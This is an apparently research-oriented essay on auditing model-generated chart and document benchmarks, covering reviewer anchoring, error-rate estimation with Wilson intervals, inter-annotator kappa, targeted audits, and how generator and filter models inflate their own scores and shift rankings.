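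Oamen and colleagues' annotators spent 200 hours editing SciFigBench's 1,000 reasoning questions, or 12 minutes per question. Before that, GPT-4o had written three candidates for every question needed, and Mistral Large 3 had rejected those that failed any of five criteria, such as being unambiguous and answerable from the image. Oamen and colleagues do not report how many questions the annotators changed, so we don't know how many faults the editing fixed. A log of edits and their reasons would have shown which faults the automatic steps missed. Zhang published such a log, with the original annotation beside each correction and evidence for the change in all but 13 entries.

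### Seeing the answer key first

Like a model verifier, a reviewer has an easier task if they see the key before answering the question. A reviewer who has to estimate Barton's bar first will probably write something near 480 mm and notice that a key of 580 is wrong, while one who sees 580 first only has to decide whether it looks about right. Psychologists use "anchoring" for the influence of a first number on later estimates and "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

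Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how many planted errors people miss when reviewing values presented as extracted by AI. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, with one such value above each table, and asked them to judge whether it was correct.

The workers caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the values that didn't meet a definition in the instructions, such as the requirement that a value cover the whole company. All the numbers were printed in the tables, so wrong answer keys for questions about bars without printed values might be harder to catch.

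Some of the workers also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong values than the others, presumably to avoid the extra work, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Asking reviewers to correct every benchmark item they reject may therefore lead to fewer rejections. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

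Everyone in this experiment saw a suggested value, so we can't tell from it how many errors the workers would have caught without one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts with or without suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them. Models scored much higher against these people's labels than against labels from people working without suggestions, with F1 rising by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tasks were subjective, so a suggestion can change someone's mind without either answer being wrong.

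Other results are less worrying. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong labels. For *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful images and text, annotators labelled 500 new examples without the model's hints. They agreed with one another about as often as when they had seen hints. Agreement should have been higher with hints if the hints had strongly pulled everyone towards the same answer. But the comparison used different examples and did not test how often people copied a wrong hint.

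None of these experiments involved reading charts, but a suggestion probably influences people most when the right answer is uncertain, such as when a bar ends between two gridlines. It therefore seems safer to hide the answer key until the reviewer has answered. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people over-relied less on an AI's recommendation when they made their own decision before seeing it.

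The same caution applies to the generator's explanation. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looking for sponsored social media posts agreed with the model more often after seeing its explanations. An explanation could still help after the reviewer has given a first answer, especially if it points to a part of the chart that is easy to check.

A benchmark builder can directly measure how seeing the answer key first affects reviewers by mixing wrong keys with correct ones and giving the same items to two groups, one that sees the key first and one that answers first. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a similar comparison, between labels that people write from scratch and model labels that people have verified. The planted errors also show what share of errors the reviewers catch.

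### Estimating the residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of faulty items left after all filtering and review. To estimate it, a builder draws items at random from the finished benchmark and has people check them carefully. If x of n sampled items are faulty, the estimated rate is p = x/n. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates compatible with that result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

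Unlike the simpler formula p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), this one still gives a sensible range when a sample contains few faults or none.

Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026), in *pdfQA*, audited a benchmark of questions about PDF documents. GPT-4.1 wrote half of the benchmark, and the other half came from older datasets written by people. Two annotators checked 200 of the model-written items and found 88% entirely correct. One annotator checked 100 of the human-written items and found 91% correct. The table compares these results with the SynthDocBench and ArXivQA audits.

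| Sample | Faulty items | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthDocBench | 4 of 100 | 4% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| pdfQA, human-written | 9 of 100 | 9% | 4.8% to 16.2% |
| pdfQA, model-written | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| ArXivQA | 37 of 100 | 37% | 28% to 47% |

The two pdfQA intervals overlap so much that we can't tell from the audit whether people or GPT-4.1 wrote the more reliable half. ArXivQA clearly has a higher error rate than SynthDocBench, provided the two teams judged faults by similar standards.

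Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that the error rate is low. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a hand check confirmed all 15 of the automated verdicts sampled from one test. With 0 errors in 15, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 20%. Estimating a rate of around 4% to within two percentage points takes about 370 items, which would take 74 hours to check at 12 minutes each.

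The sample must also represent the whole benchmark. Schimanski and colleagues sampled 50 model-written items from each of four kinds of document, but company sustainability reports supply 40% of the model-written items and only a quarter of the sample. If questions about these reports are unusually error-prone, 12% underestimates the error rate in the model-written half. The usual correction is to calculate an error rate for each kind of document and weight it by that kind's share of the benchmark.

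The error rate an audit finds also depends on when the audit is done. An automatic quality filter left 6,090 of the GPT-4.1 items, and a difficulty filter then removed the 4,108 that GPT-4o-mini answered fully correctly. As with DRBENCHER, items with wrong answer keys tend to survive such a filter. If 12% of the remaining 1,982 items are faulty and the difficulty filter removed no faulty ones, the error rate before that filter was 3.9%. In that case, an audit at that stage would have found about a third of the finished benchmark's error rate.

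The Wilson interval accounts for sampling error but not for faults that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch a share s of the faults and never reject a sound item, the true fault rate is the observed rate divided by s. For an observed rate of 4%, the true rate is 5.2% if reviewers catch 77% of faults, as Beck and colleagues' workers did with values from the wrong cell. If they catch only 31%, as with the rule-based errors, the true rate is 12.9%, which is outside the interval for 4 in 100. Careful experts should catch more faults than online workers, but a benchmark builder needs to plant errors to measure how many more.

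### Agreement between reviewers

The two pdfQA annotators agreed on 93% of the items, which sounds reassuring. But when nearly all items are sound, two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person accepts an item, then

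κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

The scale is the same as for Krippendorff's alpha, and pdfQA's kappa was only 0.53. The published figures are close to what we would get if the annotators had judged the 200 items as follows:

| | Second annotator accepts | Second annotator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator accepts | 176 | 7 |
| First annotator rejects | 7 | 10 |

Here each annotator accepts 91.5% of the items, so chance agreement is 0.915² + 0.085², or 84.4%. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.844)/(1 − 0.844), or 0.55. The annotators agree that most items are fine, but both reject only 10 of the 24 that at least one rejects.

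In this reconstruction, the 88% counts only the items that both annotators accepted. If a third person accepted all 14 disputed items, the error rate would fall from 12% to 5%. How a team settles disputes can therefore change the estimate more than several hundred extra samples would. Schimanski and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to subjective differences in judgement.

Kappa is often low despite high agreement when one category is rare. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models sorted other models' answers about who deserves credit for historical achievements. They agreed on whether one side's claim was missing altogether for 97.0% of answers, with a kappa of 0.60. The paper attributes the modest kappa to the rarity of such answers rather than to disagreement. But if both models marked a claim as missing equally often, they agreed on fewer than half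 of the answers that either model marked. Such disagreement matters more in an audit than the high overall agreement, because an audit is meant to find the rare faulty items.

Iyengar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for STORM, which is hard to compare with pdfQA's because kappa depends on how common faulty items are. High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestion. For example, if two reviewers see 580 mm before looking at Barton's bar and both accept it, they agree perfectly on a wrong answer key.

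### Random and targeted audits

Zhang looked for errors among questions that a document-reading system had answered confidently but where the benchmark had marked its answers wrong. Errors were likely there, whereas a random audit mostly checks sound items. This led to corrections to 106 of the original 1,082 annotations.

| Fault | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The recorded answer was wrong | 26 |
| The question was defective, for example because it named the wrong page or year | 19 |
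| The question had two reasonable readings, and the key fitted only one | 19 |
| The key left out part of the answer or an equally correct form of it | 16 |
| The key was "Not answerable", but the document contained an answer | 14 |
| The benchmark supplied the wrong document | 10 |
| The key gave an answer that the document did not support | 2 |

People repeatedly misread chart values by one gridline, applied survey percentages to the wrong group, or copied numbers from the row next to the right one. Zhang considers the last mistake the hardest to spot because the copied number looks plausible.

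The 106 corrections amount to 9.8% of the benchmark, which is the minimum error rate if all of them are justified. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key, but Zhang could not prove the key wrong. Counting those as errors would raise the rate to 18.6%. There could be more errors among the questions where the system matched the key, because nobody had a reason to check those.

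Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys. A system correctly answers 90% of the 950 items with correct keys, and its answers match 10 of the wrong keys. It therefore disagrees with the key on 135 items, 95 with correct keys and 40 with wrong ones. Reviewing those 135 items would expose 40 of the 50 wrong keys, whereas reviewing 135 random items would expose about seven. The true error rate is 5%, but dividing the 40 errors found by the 135 items reviewed gives 30%, and dividing them by all 1,000 items gives 4%. The review also misses the 10 wrong keys that match the system's answers, so the system still gets credit for those mistakes.

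Adding a random sample of the other 865 items solves this. If reviewers find two faults in 200 of them, about nine of the 865 are probably faulty, which gives a total of 49, or 4.9%. In general, let N_d be the number of items on which the system and the key disagree and N_a the number on which they agree. If r_d and r_a are the error rates in the two groups, the overall rate is

r = (N_d r_d + N_a r_a)/(N_d + N_a).

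### Faults that reviewers overlook

Reviewers can easily miss that a question doesn't need its image, because they usually have the chart in front of them and use it. Even a reviewer who tries the question without the chart may fail to answer it when a large model could, because the model's training data covers far more facts than the reviewer knows.

A question whose answer appears in a chart may still be answerable without looking at the chart. In Zhang's corrected benchmark, 231 of the questions labelled as drawing on a chart or figure can be answered from the document's extracted text, often because the number is printed as a chart label. This count is approximate because it comes from a single unchecked pass by one model.

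A reviewer who reads one item at a time will also rarely notice learnable shortcuts. Each of VSI-Bench's counting questions with the answer "2" looks normal on its own. Reviewers can miss duplicate questions for the same reason. The original MMLongBench-Doc contained the same question about the same document twice, with the answer key giving "46%" in one place and "Not answerable" in the other. A program that compares questions would catch this duplicate.

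Specialist content leads reviewers to reject correct items as well as accept wrong ones. Beck and colleagues showed workers a correct value, but confirming it required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of the workers judged it correctly. Had they been reviewing a benchmark, most would have rejected a sound item. *Chartography* has experts check questions from professional fields, which avoids this problem but makes each review more expensive.

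A reviewer who has the source paper's text, as *ChartFI*'s reviewers did, may overlook that a question depends on information missing from the chart. For example, someone who has just read why the Corley station moved may not notice that the rainfall chart doesn't give the reason. If a question must be answerable from the chart alone, one person should first try to answer it without the text.

### Dividing the work

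Automatic checks are better for tests that cover the whole collection or withhold the image. Programs can look for duplicates, recompute numbers and count how often each answer occurs, and models can try to answer questions without seeing the chart. People are better at judging whether a chart supports an answer, whether a second reading is reasonable and whether a refusal is the right response.

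Even a simple judgement may benefit from a program's help. One of the "Not answerable" keys that Zhang examined was for a question about "another two companies" with phone numbers in a slide presentation. Two rounds of review suggested that there were no such companies, so "none" would also be correct. A program then found that there was exactly one, so accepting "none" would have marked a false answer as correct.

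Automatic checks can also determine which items people review first. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends using disagreement among annotators to select labels for further review, and disagreement between a verifier and the key can be used the same way. Suppose a verifier disagrees with the key on 300 of 2,000 items. At 12 minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 would take 400 hours. Reviewing the 300 disputed items and a random 200 of the others would take 100 hours and still give an estimate of the residual error rate.

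Edited items should go through the automatic checks again. A reviewer might find "What does the axis show?" unclear and change it to "What does the rainfall axis show?" The new question is clear, but a model can now answer it without seeing the chart.

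## How generators and filters affect scores and rankings

Even careful filtering and review leave some wrong answer keys in a benchmark. How far they distort a comparison depends on how many there are and on which models agree with them. Let e be the share of items with wrong keys, t a model's accuracy on the items with correct keys, and w how often the model gives the same wrong answer as a wrong key. Its score is then

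S = (1 − e)t + ew.

Suppose a tenth of the answer keys are wrong and two models both have a true accuracy of 95%. The first model matches the wrong keys 5% of the time and scores 86.0%. The second shares many of the generator's misreadings, so it matches the wrong keys 60% of the time and scores 91.5%. Their scores differ by 5.5 points, although they read charts equally well.

Both scores are below 95%. Since S − t = e(w − t), wrong keys raise a model's score above its true accuracy only if w is greater than t. Usually they lower every score, but by different amounts. If model A is more accurate than model B, B still comes out ahead when

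e(w_B − w_A) > (1 − e)(t_A − t_B).

If 10% of the keys are wrong and B's w is 55 points higher than A's, B can be up to 6.1 points less accurate than A and still score higher. If 2% of the keys are wrong, the limit falls to 1.1 points. An error rate too low to reorder models that are far apart can therefore still change which model ranks first when the leaders are within a point of each other.

Agreeing with wrong answer keys is one source of self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test it helped write or filter. A generator may also write questions that suit it, even if every key is correct, and a filter may keep the questions its verifier can answer.

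### Shared mistakes and familiar questions

The best measurements of the generator's advantage come from text-only tests. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and of language understanding, then gave every test to every model. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of a group of reference models. They calculated the same ratio on a human-written benchmark and subtracted it from the first. The difference, called self-bias, averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 adds about six points to a model's score.

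They then had each model supply only one part of a test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Advantage in mathematics | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer keys to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys are therefore the main cause, accounting for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the self-bias measured on the complete tests, so the effects must overlap. The figure for the choice of questions is less certain than the others because OpenAI's o3-mini was used instead of the human annotators. On average, o3-mini judged about 12% of the keys in the generated mathematics tests to be wrong, close to the 10% in the example above.

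A model that generates a benchmark's questions does not always choose its own answer keys when it takes the test, whether those keys are right or wrong. In LiveXiv, GPT-4o wrote all the questions and keys, but when Shabtay and colleagues gave it the finished test, it chose the key on only 60.3% of the figure questions and 54.5% of the table questions. It had received more than the image when it wrote the questions, and it had to reply directly with a letter when it took the test. Changing the prompt, the image resolution and the sampling temperature made little difference.

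Translation is useful for separating the effects because a test can consist of texts to translate, without an answer key that might contain errors. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English. The model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, and each model ranked itself first.

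| Model | Average rank it gave itself | Average rank the other two gave it | Difference | Difference when a separate program scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 | 1.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The last column applies to most chart tests, where a program compares the answer with a key. Most of the bias disappeared for Claude when a separate program did the scoring, but most of it remained for GPT-4.1. The bias that separate scoring removed could return in a chart test with open-ended answers if one of the models being tested grades them.

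Xu and colleagues found that each model's texts resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. Some of Gemini's and GPT-4.1's texts broke down into repeated phrases, and the model that wrote such a text translated it better than the others did. These effects were strongest in languages that the models write poorly. In widely used languages, all three models translated almost perfectly, which made any bias hard to measure, so English questions about charts may have less of it.

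Another of their results probably matters more for charts. When a model had to write a reference translation along with each text, its texts were easier to translate. For Gemini's texts in Bemba, the average error score of the translations fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A chart generator also usually writes the question and the answer together, so it may avoid charts or details that it reads poorly. The resulting questions would all have correct answer keys, but they would not test some of the generator's weaknesses.

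### Filters that favour or handicap a model

An agreement filter raises its verifier's score more when the verifier's mistakes are consistent. Suppose the verifier answers 80% of a set of valid questions correctly. If it always fails the same 20%, the filter removes those questions and the verifier then scores 100%. Another model that also scores 80%, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, stays at 80%. If the verifier instead has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt, filtering doesn't change its expected score.

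Real verifiers fall somewhere between these two cases. The verifier for VeriSciQA, o4-mini, scored below Gemini 3 Flash on it, so a verifier does not necessarily rank first. But filtering may still have raised o4-mini's score by several points, since nobody reported how the two models compare on the unfiltered items.

Filters for difficulty have the opposite effect. pdfQA removed questions that GPT-4o-mini answered fully correctly, which would put GPT-4o-mini at a disadvantage on the finished test. Similar models would also lose some questions they find easy. B-Clean deletes questions that the models being compared can answer without the image, and the same kind of selection may partly explain why their rankings change afterward.

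#### Claude Sonnet's lead on LiveXiv

LiveXiv provides the best evidence on figures, but that evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet, the verifier, scored 75.4% on the figure questions, against 66.6% for the runner-up, Qwen2-VL. On tables it led by 83.5% to 62.1%. Shabtay and colleagues suggest that Claude's design suits these tasks, but warn that the filter may have favoured questions that Claude can solve.

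A rough calculation suggests that the filter might account for Claude's whole lead on figures, but probably not on tables. In the earlier example, in which a fifth of the original keys were wrong, the filter removed 126 of every 1,000 items. If Claude had failed all 126, which is the worst case, its score without the filter would be 65.9% on figures and 73.0% on tables. Qwen2-VL would then be slightly ahead on figures if it did as well on the removed items as on the rest. On tables, Claude would still lead, because the runner-up would reach only 66.9% even if it answered every removed item correctly.

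Claude also came first on three older benchmarks that it had not filtered: ChartQA, DocVQA (scanned documents) and AI2D. It led by 5.1 points on ChartQA and by less than a point on the other two, where the leading models scored close to or above 94%. These results support the view that Claude was good at reading figures and documents, but not that its lead should be as large as it was on LiveXiv.

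Shabtay and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o filtered them. In their detailed results, Claude stayed first on both figures and tables, but GPT-4o fell four places on figures and InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD fell five. They nevertheless report that the rankings were unaffected. GPT-4o's score dropped by 4.7 points, while the scores of the other 16 models rose by 3.6 on average. In the appendix, they accept that writing the questions gives a model some advantage.

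The swap also widened Claude's lead on figures from about 9 to 12 points and narrowed its lead on tables from about 21 to 14. Claude had a role in both versions, so the comparison cannot show how Claude would score on a test it neither wrote nor filtered.

A later version of LiveXiv gives similar evidence. GPT-4o, Claude and a large Qwen model shared the writing and filtering of its questions. GPT-4o scored 51% on questions about figures, down from 59% in the previous version, while Claude stayed at 78% and the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B moved from 68% to 69%. The two versions use different papers, so the change of generators may not be the only cause. Shabtay and colleagues regard the bias from using a single generator as small because the overall order of the models stayed similar. That is fair for a table of 17 models with scores from 24% to 75%, but an eight-point change is large when choosing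 between GPT-4o and a close rival.

### What a hand-checked subset can show

Removing faulty items from a sample and testing the models again is a direct way to see whether errors matter. Shabtay and colleagues checked 1,000 LiveXiv items by hand, half about figures and half about tables, and compared each model's score on this subset with its score on the whole test. The average absolute change was 2.3 points on figures and 2.1 on tables, and no model moved more than two places in the ranking. The researchers take this as evidence that the automatic pipeline is robust.

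Chance alone would produce changes of about this size. A model that scores 50% on the full test will typically differ from that score by almost 2 points on a random 500 items, even if none are removed. The result rules out a very large overall effect, but it doesn't show that the keys are accurate. The paper also doesn't report how many items failed the check, which would have given an error rate.

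On figures, the change in score also varied with model strength. The three best models gained 3.7 to 5.1 points on the checked items, and the five worst lost 1.3 to 3.4. The formula predicts that strong models gain most when wrong keys are removed, because t − S = e(t − w) and their t is far above their w. For a model that mostly guesses, t and w are both close to the chance rate, so removing wrong keys changes its score little. The average over 17 models, several of which were barely better than guessing, therefore understates the effect on the models people would want to compare. The pattern is weaker on tables, where Claude gained 5.6 points but one of its two nearest rivals lost 1.9.

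### Agreement with human-written tests

A model-written test with a few faults might still rank models in the same order as a good human-written one. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tested this in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, using text passages for which people had already written questions. Thirteen language models each wrote new questions about the passages, and the researchers compared model rankings on the new questions with those on the human-written ones.

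They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Who wrote the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Five models together | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The high correlations apply to multiple choice, and even there they depend heavily on the generator. GPT-4.1 mini, though a capable model, wrote long questions with so much detail that all the models scored near 100% in multiple choice. Accuracy on its questions had a correlation of only 0.28 with accuracy on the human-written test.

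There are two reasons to be cautious about the figure of 0.92. First, the 13 models range from small ones with three billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and almost any reasonable test would rank the weakest below the strongest. Second, Llama 4 Maverick, the model whose test agreed best with the human benchmark, had rewritten most of that benchmark's questions so that they made sense without the passage, and another step added wrong options to them. Majurski and Matuszek report that the results hardly changed when they used two other models for the rewriting, which makes this less of a concern.

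They also had gpt-oss-120b write questions from textbooks in six of the subjects covered by MMLU-Pro. The rank correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.83, although a check of 120 items found that nine (7.5%) were badly formed or had wrong answers. A ranking can evidently be roughly correct despite that error rate, but they do not yet consider their method suitable for comparing frontier models.

#### Valid but easier questions

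Generated questions can also be valid and still fail to replace those that people write. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two reading tests: CondaQA, about the meaning of negation, and DROP, about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo did poorly with the instructions written for human workers, so the researchers developed new prompts and filters over several rounds. With these, 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions met the original guidelines.

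Both tests also include small edits that should change the answer, such as changing a passage so that a fire destroys a man's guitar instead of sparing it. A model passes the whole set only if it answers every version correctly, which is hard to do by matching words. Language researchers who compared the edits generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's to the human ones for following the guidelines. But models found GPT-4 Turbo's versions easier, and they ranked differently on the human-written versions, particularly when they had to answer the whole set correctly.

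Gill and colleagues think the generated edits may have followed the guidelines better because they were simpler. If so, reviewers who check only validity could approve the items that make a test easier. The difference for DROP may also be partly due to its original workers having to write questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, a requirement GPT-4 Turbo did not have.

These tests cover text, but Efat and colleagues found a similar result with their benchmark of figures that contain several charts. All its human-written questions came from one person, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to that person's style.

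*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) finds that an easier test can keep much of the ranking. It contains 62,899 documents that language models wrote, each for a specified subject, genre and audience. The tasks are to sort and find documents as a library would. Bommarito tested 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison, and then repeated the subject task on human-written material. The models' ranking on SHELF had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on passages from old books and 0.77 with their ranking on library catalogue records. The correlation between the book and catalogue rankings was 0.96. With only 24 models, the uncertainty in these figures is large.

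The scores themselves were much higher on SHELF. A simple classifier reached 0.88 out of 1 when trained and tested on SHELF, 0.51 on the books and 0.56 on the catalogue records. One reason is that the model-written documents named their own subject about three times as often as the book passages did. Deleting the words that named the subject lowered scores on SHELF by 3.4 points but left the order of the models almost unchanged. Hints in chart questions could likewise raise scores with little effect on rankings, as long as they help every model about equally.

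#### When the human test is the one at fault

A new test can disagree with a human-written benchmark without being the less accurate of the two. GPT-4o's average rank was 2.3 on ChartQA, DocVQA and AI2D but 4.0 on LiveXiv, and two InternLM models fell by more than four places. Shabtay and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the older benchmarks during training. Yuan and colleagues similarly attribute some of the apparent disadvantages in their results to human-benchmark scores inflated by such exposure.

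LiveXiv's questions also differ from those in the older benchmarks, so a model could drop in rank simply because it reads scientific figures less well than receipts or school diagrams. For a fairer comparison, people would write new questions about the same recent figures without seeing the generated ones. Nobody has yet done this for LiveXiv.

### Reducing the advantage

Mixing questions from several generators dilutes each one's advantage. If a model gains seven points on its own questions and writes a seventh of the test, it gains one point overall. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, this simple step did most of the work:

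| Test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| One generator, with repaired topics, wording and keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Several generators in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Several generators, weighted | 0.014 | 0.94 |

To repair the answer keys, a generator reviews the other models' answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes its own answer. The share of keys that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The weighting gives a larger share of the test to generators whose results agree with the whole mixture's. This works if the generators make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same one, they get a larger share and a generator that got the answer right gets a smaller one.

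A test that mixes questions from several models can be unfair to other models even when self-bias is low. Each model that helped write it has an advantage over a new model from another company. The gap will be small with seven generators but could be a few points with two.

Builders can avoid this by not using any of the models being tested to generate or verify questions. But the strongest models are usually among those being tested, so a weaker one may have to write the answer keys. Suppose a strong model writes a test that it will also take, 4% of the keys are wrong, and it matches those wrong keys 55 percentage points more often than its rivals do. It gains 2.2 points over them. If a weaker outside model writes the test, 10% of the keys might be wrong, but the tested models might match them at rates only 10 points apart, which would shift their relative scores by one point. The ranking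 is fairer, but a model that reads every chart correctly scores about 90% instead of 96%.

Excluding a model by name may not be enough either, because a newer model from the same company may have learned from similar data, and even unrelated models often share errors. Xu and colleagues say that using a frontier model to test open models is still reliable if the gap in quality is large. This fits the inequality at the start of this section, since a large difference in accuracy outweighs a moderate difference in w.

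If the models that generate the questions must also be tested on them, a benchmark builder can record each question's generator and filters and publish separate scores for each combination. The builder can then compare two models using only the questions that neither model generated or filtered. If seven models generate equal shares of the questions and none of the tested models filters them, five sevenths of the test remains for comparing any two of the seven.

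Rotating the roles causes a problem for benchmarks that estimate some scores instead of measuring them. To save money, Shabtay and colleagues retest only three to five older models on each new version of LiveXiv and predict the rest. Their method assigns each model a skill θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A single value of θ cannot represent a model that does better on questions it wrote. A model whose role has changed since the last version should therefore take the new test instead of receiving a predicted score.

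Fixing the answer before a model writes anything removes the main source of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. SHELF does this by specifying each document's subject in the request to the model that writes it. When four language models sorted these documents by subject, Bommarito found that they had no consistent advantage on documents written by models of the same family, with differences ranging from 5.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher. The same approach works for charts drawn from stored data if a program calculates the answer key and someone confirms that the drawn chart matches the data. The choice and wording of the questions can still favour the generator, but these effects were much smaller on the text tests.

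For an existing benchmark, a hand audit can supply the missing numbers in the formula. Reviewers estimate e from a random sample, then count how often each model matches the wrong keys that they found, which gives w. A model's true accuracy is then

t = (S − ew)/(1 − e).

For the model in the first example, this is (0.915 − 0.06)/0.90, or 95%. An audit of 400 items at that error rate would find about 40 wrong keys, enough to estimate w to within about 15 points. This makes t uncertain by about 1.7 points, before allowing for the uncertainty in e and in the score itself. The correction can therefore reveal a five-point advantage, but it can't show which of two models a point apart is better.
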